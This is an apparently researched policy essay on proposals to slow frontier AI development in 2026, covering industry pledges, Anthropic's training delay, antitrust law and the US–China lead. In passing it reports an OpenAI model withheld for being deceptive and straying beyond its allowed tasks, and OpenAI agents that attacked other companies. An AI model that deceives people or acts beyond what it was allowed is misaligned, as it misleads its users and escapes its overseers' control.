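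The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, as Basu reported. Both can be right about the text, but Sacks thought it made a law unnecessary and Amodei saw it as a foundation for one.

Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had also turned down a form of Amodei's third step, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The White House did, however, set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline can help the two governments manage an accident, but it doesn't stop them from racing.

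### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, four weeks after elections that gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. This time he wrote mainly for legislators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five elements Amodei wanted in any law, which go much further than the Accord.

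| Amodei's principle | What the law would do | What the September Accord has |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Internal monitoring, with reports to the company's own board |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and let the government block a model | An outside auditor, but no power to block |
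| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators roughly the access of an employee | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period | Nothing |
| Pacing the frontier | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Nothing |

The fourth and fifth principles both concern speed. The fourth is about a loop in which a new model immediately helps to build a better one, which then does the same. Amodei suggested that companies should have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The fifth covers progress from any source. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted his proposal to block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding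 improvements in safety and security". Such a rule would set no speed limit in advance, so a company could go as fast as it liked if its safety work kept up, but somebody would still have to judge whether it had.

Amodei wrote that he wanted a law because a single company that behaved badly could endanger everybody, even if most others behaved perfectly. He was also admitting a weakness in his September plan, since a voluntary agreement among three or four developers might hold and still fail to protect anyone if a fifth stayed out.

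The law he wants may take some time. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. But Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate on safety.

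OpenAI's response was friendly enough for Mowshowitz to discuss it under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace", but friendly statements from OpenAI were no longer news after September. Amodei had accompanied his proposals with changes at his own company. If a rival matched those changes, the public would learn much more than it could from another friendly statement.

### What the companies did

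Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, the model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable.

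Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over China, assuming that it doesn't make up the time later. It might do so by using more computing power to finish training sooner and by moving reassigned staff back.

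Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between finishing a model and using it for research on making future models more capable. Two weeks add about 4% to a generation that takes a year, but they would add 50% if AI systems ever cut that time to four weeks. The rule therefore slows Anthropic very little now and would cause a substantial delay mainly in the situation that frightens Amodei most, when the company would also have the strongest reason to drop it.

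These steps are small, but many people had said developers would not show this kind of restraint. Under its own safety policy, Anthropic promises a delay only when it is clearly ahead of its rivals or when all of them have shown that they are being careful. Neither condition seems to have held in November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that OpenAI's newest public model was roughly level with Anthropic's. Anthropic slowed down anyway, which counts against the weakest version of the claim that the race is unavoidable, which is that no developer will slow down alone.

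OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it after its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal added that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. In November, OpenAI wrote that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

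OpenAI gave up sales and publicity by holding back a finished model. But it would have had a commercial reason to do so even if it had no competitors, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them. Withholding a model also does not necessarily slow research, because the developer can still use it internally to build the next one. This is why Amodei wants the law to cover internal use.

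OpenAI's decision to postpone selling shares to the public is even weaker evidence, because the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, as Basu reported. On the day of the Accord, it also presented products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. These actions are consistent with caution about the most capable models, but they suggest that OpenAI was still competing.

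Publicly visible progress did not slow. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, beating the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this release added roughly four months' progress.

The evaluator METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need to do them. On 20 November METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by about 30% in six weeks, which gives some idea of how far a company could fall behind if it paused for that long and its rivals didn't.

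METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. The researchers thought that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

### Why two months cannot settle it

These figures mostly measure decisions that companies made before September, so they don't show that the talk that month was empty. Developers spend months training a model and then more time refining and testing it. Fable 5.2 came out eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, so Anthropic must have done much of the work on it before he called for a slower pace. The delay he announced in November won't show up in the record until 2027, because it concerns a model that the public has not seen.

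The ten weeks between the essay and METR's report are also too short for the measures to show a slowdown, being less than two thirds of the time in which time horizons double. If every developer had halved its speed on 12 September, with immediate effect, time horizons would have grown by about 24% in those ten weeks instead of 55%. One unusually good or bad model could hide a difference of that size, and in reality the effect could not have been immediate.

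A slowdown is also hard to judge by the speed of progress, because pacing means going more slowly than one otherwise would, and nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone. If AI doubles a company's speed and the company then slows by a quarter, it still moves 1.5 times as fast as before. Amodei warned in September that under his plan "progress will still seem fast".

He may be right, but his claim fits both fast and slow progress, so it needs some other test. Companies' decisions are better evidence than scores, such as when each company starts a large training run, how much of its staff and computing power it gives to safety, and whether it uses a model internally that it has refused to release. Outsiders mostly learn about these decisions when a company chooses to announce them, and companies are more likely to announce a delay than an acceleration. Embedded evaluators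 could correct for that if their contracts let them publish what they see.

### Sincere or self-interested

A developer can have selfish reasons to endorse a slowdown other than regulatory capture, the motive that Sacks suspects. One that has fallen behind would like the leaders to slow down so that it can catch up. One that has just had a public accident, as OpenAI had, may want to be seen taking safety seriously, and Altman's explanation was partly about maintaining confidence in American companies. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their staff months before its agents began to attack other companies. That makes it harder to believe that safety had always been the priority, though people sometimes change their minds after an accident.

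Even alarming statements can be self-serving. Basu reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies have a legal reason to mention every danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than the same words would be elsewhere.

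The charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's November proposals rather badly. An established company seeking protection from a federal law would want it to replace stricter state laws and shield the company from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei proposed that states remain free to go further in most areas, and that a company that had obeyed the law still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is usually hard on Amodei, strongly agreed with him here. Other parts of the package would suit Anthropic very well, especially tighter export controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation. Large companies can also afford licensed testers more easily than small ones, although a law that covered only frontier models would affect few small companies.

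Whether the endorsements of 12 September were sincere matters mainly when restraint hurts a company's business and nobody is watching. Otherwise, a company that supports a limit because it fears disaster and one that supports it to please the public will both keep to it while their reasons last. The best evidence of a company's motive is therefore a sacrifice it didn't need to make, and the endorsements involved no sacrifice.

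Anthropic's delay is a better candidate, but it is unclear how much the company gave up. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, people who consider the race unavoidable would have expected investors to punish the delay, and they did not. If investors like caution, Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggested, and other companies have less to fear from following it.

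The delay also partly meets the dare Sacks issued in September. Anthropic slowed down slightly, before any law required it and without a public promise from anyone else to do the same.

Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other company would follow. A matching delay at OpenAI or Google would be the first sign that rivals were responding to one another's restraint as well as their speed. If neither company delays, Anthropic will face a harder decision than it did in November. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, and by then its competitors may already be training the models that would overtake it.

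## Whether antitrust law permits an agreement to slow down

If OpenAI or Google matches Anthropic's delay, its lawyers will want to be able to show that it made the decision alone. American law lets any company slow down for almost any reason, but it restricts rivals much more when they agree to slow down together. A few messages between executives can be enough to turn separate decisions into an agreement.

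### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids separate businesses from agreeing to restrain trade. In game theory terms, it deliberately keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. Two bakers would both earn more if they both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so their customers get cheap bread. If the bakers escape this dilemma by agreeing to keep prices high, they have formed a cartel. AI developers who want to slow down together have to escape a dilemma with the same structure, so their agreement can look like a cartel even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

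Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal outright, or "per se", whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers and, generally, agreements simply to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants, who often win these cases, may answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible.

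Competitors can break antitrust law without fixing prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled the same year. They had allegedly held back technology that would have made the air cleaner. AI developers who agreed to slow down because they feared superintelligence would have a much better motive, but they would also be agreeing to innovate more slowly than they could.

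The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and so to dangerous buildings and bridges. Without examining whether this was true, the Court held that defendants cannot rely on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

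Amodei's case for pacing is structured much like the engineers' argument, since he thinks commercial competition leads companies to take too little care. A judge who followed the 1978 decision strictly might refuse to hear evidence about how dangerous the race is. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

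The companies' best hope is to argue that a restraint helps competition. In a 1999 case about dentists' advertising, the Supreme Court thought that some limits on advertisements might help patients who cannot judge a dentist's quality, and it asked for a fuller inquiry. AI customers can't easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one either, so shared tests might help companies compete on safety. The argument is weaker for a limit on speed, because progress is a large part of what the companies sell.

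### From sharing incidents to capping speed

No court has ruled on any form of cooperation that AI companies have discussed, so the table gives only a rough idea of how risky each would be.

| What rivals do | How a court would probably treat it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research separately | There is no agreement to judge | Almost none |
| Share information about incidents and flaws | Rule of reason | Low, unless they also discuss prices or release plans |
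| Test each other's models | Rule of reason | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Write common safety standards | Rule of reason | Low if the standards are open to all, higher if they shut out competitors |
| Agree to delay releases or limit speed | Possibly illegal outright | High |
| Agree to halt development | Possibly illegal outright | High |

Even a modest delay can fall into the risky part of the table. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the government examine their unreleased models for longer than the 30 days in a voluntary federal scheme. Each might willingly allow 90 days if its rivals did too, but fear losing ground if it did so alone. To make sure they all waited, they would have to agree on release dates, which is close to agreeing on output.

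Companies may, however, watch one another and respond, a practice that courts call conscious parallelism and that is legal in itself. If Anthropic announces a delay, OpenAI can match it. But in 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a public call with investors to propose terms on which it and its only rival could end a price war. A conditional commitment such as "we will wait if you wait" is uncomfortably similar. Two companies in a stag hunt need talks, public promises and proof of compliance to trust each other, and a plaintiff would offer all three as evidence of a conspiracy.

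### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes *Buist v. Anthropic*, which four subscribers filed on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and want to represent everyone who pays for the four companies' chatbots.

The subscribers allege a price-fixing conspiracy that, unusually, took place in public, through Amodei's September essay and his rivals' endorsements of it. They point to Altman's statement two days after the essay that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". They also allege private dealings, including a working group that had met regularly since July, and cite OpenAI's disclosure of its talks with Anthropic and Google.

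The subscribers say that they pay for a stream of improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. They would lose $120 million a year. Antitrust law triples damages, so the award would be $360 million, and a court can require any one defendant to pay all of it.

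The case has obvious weaknesses. A 2007 Supreme Court decision requires a complaint to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not a promise to follow it. Altman's clearest promise in September was to admit evaluators, which does not limit any company's output. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because OpenAI did not name it as part of the talks and Musk's contribution on 12 September was largely a post that said "Dario is right".

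The subscribers also concede that any slowdown had not yet affected the products they use. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November beat the earlier trend, which will not make a loss easier to prove. But the subscribers have also asked for an injunction, and for that they need to show only a threatened loss.

By 3 October the subscribers had served all four companies, and none had responded. The court had not allowed the subscribers to represent anyone but themselves. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is scheduled to hold the first case conference on 23 December. Even if the subscribers lose, their suit may make companies more cautious, because plaintiffs' lawyers can read internal messages if a case survives its early stages.

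### The attempts to get an exemption

Members of Congress were working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. The Republican congressman Bob Latta proposed one in the House in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a clause that gets into it has a good chance of becoming law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

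The July amendment would have let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, Schiff and Banks (2026) proposed a stand-alone bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that would also protect the agreements themselves. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce one of six kinds of risk. These include biological and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers.

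To use this protection, companies would have to tell the Justice Department in advance which risk they had in mind and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its permission. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the dangers worse.

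That condition about purpose would be hard to meet. A plaintiff could point to Amodei's assurance that companies would not sacrifice commercial advantage, and to Altman's remark about maintaining confidence in American AI, as signs of a second purpose. A general limit on capability growth would also qualify less easily than, for example, a waiting period before a model may help build its successor, because the companies have to name a specific risk.

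Google supports the bill. In a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), Google's head of government affairs praised the bill's clear rules for sharing information about threats and working on standards, and did not mention delays. An article in Just Security argues that the bill is urgently needed, but it was written by people who drafted an earlier proposal of this kind and whose organization advised the bill's sponsors.

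Amodei's essay made the subject far more contentious. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks, as Huamani reported, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves.

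By then the companies had approached both Congress and the regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. A moat is business jargon for whatever protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of wanting that protection.

Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but the two requests are consistent. For a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do, either a law that binds everyone or permission to make a deal would work. A company that wants to protect its position might also ask for both. Making both requests is therefore weak evidence of a company's motive, and the details of what it asks for are more informative.

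Altman replied to Amodei that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin giving the public confidence that companies meet consistent safety requirements. He was probably right about the law if he meant outside evaluators and common tests, but his legal position would be much weaker if he meant an agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI.

### Routes short of an exemption

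Companies can ask the government about a plan before they carry it out. The Justice Department responds with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the two agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days. A more lasting problem is that a favourable letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing, and four customers have already sued.

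General guidance would help too, but there is less of it than there used to be. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a note by the law firm Wiley. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover.

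The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, asked for clear "safe harbors" (rules defining what is guaranteed to be legal) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), asked for safe harbors that depend partly on market power and complained that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most. Such a rule would probably give frontier developers little protection, since they have most of the market power.

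Cybersecurity provides a precedent for guidance followed by a law. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. Sharing this information was much less controversial than a slowdown, yet the exemption came 20 months after the guidance. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a great deal could change in that time.

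Developers could also cooperate through a standards body, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up. Courts usually accept technical standards, because customers benefit when products are safe and work together. They are less likely to accept a standard that companies use against a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes, which they said were a fire hazard. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but a maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict in its favor worth millions of dollars. An AI standards body that let its founders decide what smaller developers may build would risk the same kind of suit.

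The safest route is a law that applies to every developer, because a company that obeys a legal limit has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together, even one that would reduce competition, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The subscribers told the court that they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption.

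Most specialists who have commented seem to think that the existing legal routes are enough, with some help. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts the harder question of how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

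Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Several suggested business review letters. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published no names or numbers, so the survey is only a rough guide to what specialists think.

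The experts disagreed about whether current law can handle the problem. One objected that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. If so, agency guidance can reassure companies that share information or write standards, but it cannot make an agreement to slow down legal.

### Who should set the pace

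Some critics would oppose a private agreement even if it were legal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning the race at the time, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He points out that banks accept on-site inspectors because the government requires it and can fine them. He wants public authorities to decide how fast the industry may go, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies.

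In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not reject safety talks altogether, and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

The worry about entrenchment is serious. Suppose three companies with roughly equal models agree to improve them by no more than a fixed amount each year. Each could then spend less on training without fear of losing customers to the others. This would make their business more profitable and less risky, which would give them a strong incentive to keep judging AI dangerous even after it had become safe. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were slowing down for safety or for profit.

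Defenders of coordination can reply that antitrust law assumes competition mainly affects companies and their customers, which isn't true here. When bakers compete, the public gains because customers benefit and the bakers bear the cost. If companies race to build something that may kill people who never bought it, much of the risk falls on outsiders. But a similar argument applies to pollution, and the usual remedy for pollution is a law, which is what Karpf wants, rather than an agreement among companies.

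A better reply is that, without an agreement or a law, the company most willing to hurry already sets the pace of AI development, and nobody elected that company either. Forbidding the companies to coordinate does not give the decision to the public. It does keep them from adding collusion to the power they already have, which has some value, but it does not reduce the danger from racing.

A limit on speed also doesn't have to protect the leaders. If it applies only to models beyond the current frontier, companies that are behind can keep improving until they catch up, and the leaders will probably lose customers to them. The leaders are much more likely to become entrenched if the limit applies to everyone at once, or if newcomers need their approval. It would also help if an agreement expired automatically and the public could read it. The Schiff and Banks bill does badly on transparency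 because it would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret.

The critics' position is strongest when a government is willing to act. Amodei moved towards that position in November, when he asked for a law that would moderate progress across the industry. The position is harder to apply while the president dismisses the danger. Companies would then most need a private pact, but making one would mean overruling an elected government's decision to press ahead. That may seem justified to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but anyone who puts it near zero will see four companies restricting an industry for their own benefit.

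### A barrier or an excuse

Antitrust law is a real barrier to a private agreement to limit the speed of AI development or halt it, and a company's lawyer would advise against signing one. The company could lose a great deal of money. In principle, the Justice Department could also prosecute its executives, who would face up to ten years in prison, though it normally reserves criminal charges for offences such as price-fixing.

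Antitrust law is a much lower barrier to cooperation that leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. AI companies have already done a good deal of this, but legal worries still get in the way. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had to be careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". All of them would profit from stopping distillation, so a lack of motivation can't explain why they haven't discussed it. Just Security is probably right that legal uncertainty discourages some of this cooperation. Guidance from the antitrust agencies could remove most of that uncertainty.

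Antitrust law is no excuse for failing to do what a company can do by itself. It does not prevent a developer from admitting evaluators, delaying a model, moving staff to safety work or publishing the conditions under which it would stop, as long as the developer has not agreed on these steps with its rivals. Anthropic, for example, did not need a waiver for its delay in November.

A company that says the law prevents it from going further could also test that claim by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The request would describe the limit the company has in mind and name the rivals that would have to accept it. The department might well refuse, but Congress would then have a definite proposal to consider.

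## Rivals outside an agreement, and whether promises can be checked

A company that asked the Justice Department about an agreement to limit the speed of AI development could name OpenAI and Google as partners. Naming DeepSeek or Alibaba would achieve little, because American law can't make a Chinese company slow down in China. Even the American partners would want evidence that the others were keeping their promises. Pessimists about cooperation rely most on these two difficulties.

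Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The length of any slowdown that leaves China out would therefore depend on the size of that lead, which nobody can measure directly.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The usual way to estimate the lead is to test a Chinese model and look up when an American model first did equally well. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, on which American models have held the top score since 2023. It also compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so they are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models generally. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a separate figure for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*, and Sacks and Amodei have made their own estimates.

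| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, overall | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, overall | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Sacks's estimate for China | June 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei's estimate for China | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

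Part of the spread comes from the method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is seldom an American model with the same score as the Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the lag without one. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind the weaker American model and 5 months behind the stronger one. The third method, which the essay favors, draws a line between the two American scores. The line reaches 155 in April, which makes the lag 8 months.

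The choice of test matters even more. In a SPAR Research tracker last updated in March 2026, the gap varied almost fivefold from one measure to another. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. That figure measures a difference in test scores, not a length of time, and it may make the models look closer than they are because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.

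A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months in 2026, which corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the older trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take seven months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 eleven months later, a rate of 24 points a year. At that rate, it takes four months. So Chinese developers may look closer in time mainly because the leaders are improving faster.

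Judging from this evidence, the lead in models the public can use seems to be four to nine months. The lead in unreleased models could be longer or shorter, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

### What seven months would buy

If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers carried on, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. If the American developers worked at half speed instead, the lead would last fourteen months, but the total delay to their work would still be only seven months.

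The result changes if Chinese developers slow down too, even unintentionally. Some of their progress comes from studying and copying American models, so they have less to copy when American developers slow down. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that Chinese developers lose half as much speed as American ones.

| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Total delay |
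|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 months | 14 months |

*America First*, an essay on pacing, argues that a coordinated slowdown in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. It adds that American companies could delay publishing new abilities more than they slow their internal work. That would protect their lead but defeat much of the purpose of pacing, because Amodei's greatest fear is what companies do with powerful models internally.

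Whether seven months, or even fourteen, is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, since the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

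### Copying, theft and downloads

Copying through distillation can make a lead shorter than it looks. Tokenfeed reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why such copying is hard to spot.

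On 8 September, three American security agencies took up the charge, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They were right that the technique is standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

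People disagree about how much the copying matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. People who believe this therefore have less reason to fear that China would race past than people who think Chinese companies could do nearly as well alone.

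Theft is a worse problem than distillation. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, erasing a seven-month lead. For this reason, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the lead "functionally illusory" and notes that frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. Parrack considers this weakness a reason for pacing, which would give developers time to improve their security.

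Downloadable models pose a different problem because nobody can recall them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a company that withholds a dangerous ability delays its spread by roughly that long. Defenders can use that time, but the company can't prevent the spread permanently unless the developers of open-weight models withhold the ability too.

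### The lead in computing power

Parrack thinks computing power is a better measure of the American lead than the usual one, months of research. He puts the advantage in computing power at about nine to one and considers it far more durable than a few months of research. Bogaart and colleagues give a somewhat lower ratio, finding that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. Anthropic said in a May 2026 paper, summarized by The Decoder, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It said Chinese developers had nevertheless stayed close because of smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation.

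The national advantage in computing power is split among several American companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at once. On these figures, an American company whose models were no better than its rival's could match the rival's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety work or serving customers.

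He also considers what happens if China puts half its computing power into research. If the United States matched that amount, it would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, so the United States could deploy 17 times as many AI workers in its economy and military. This is a good answer to the fear that slower research means weakness in every area. But a larger number of weaker systems would not reassure someone who fears, as Aschenbrenner did, that a small lead in superintelligence could decide everything.

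The argument also depends on export controls that work. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips. The MATCH Act would bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. However, the administration has been willing to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

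Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, allies and engineers also matter. If it wouldn't, falling a few months behind would be a setback rather than a catastrophe, and Amodei's limit would be a matter of degree. Nobody has shown how large a Chinese lead would have to be to become dangerous.

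### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits. After their summit in September 2026, the American side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

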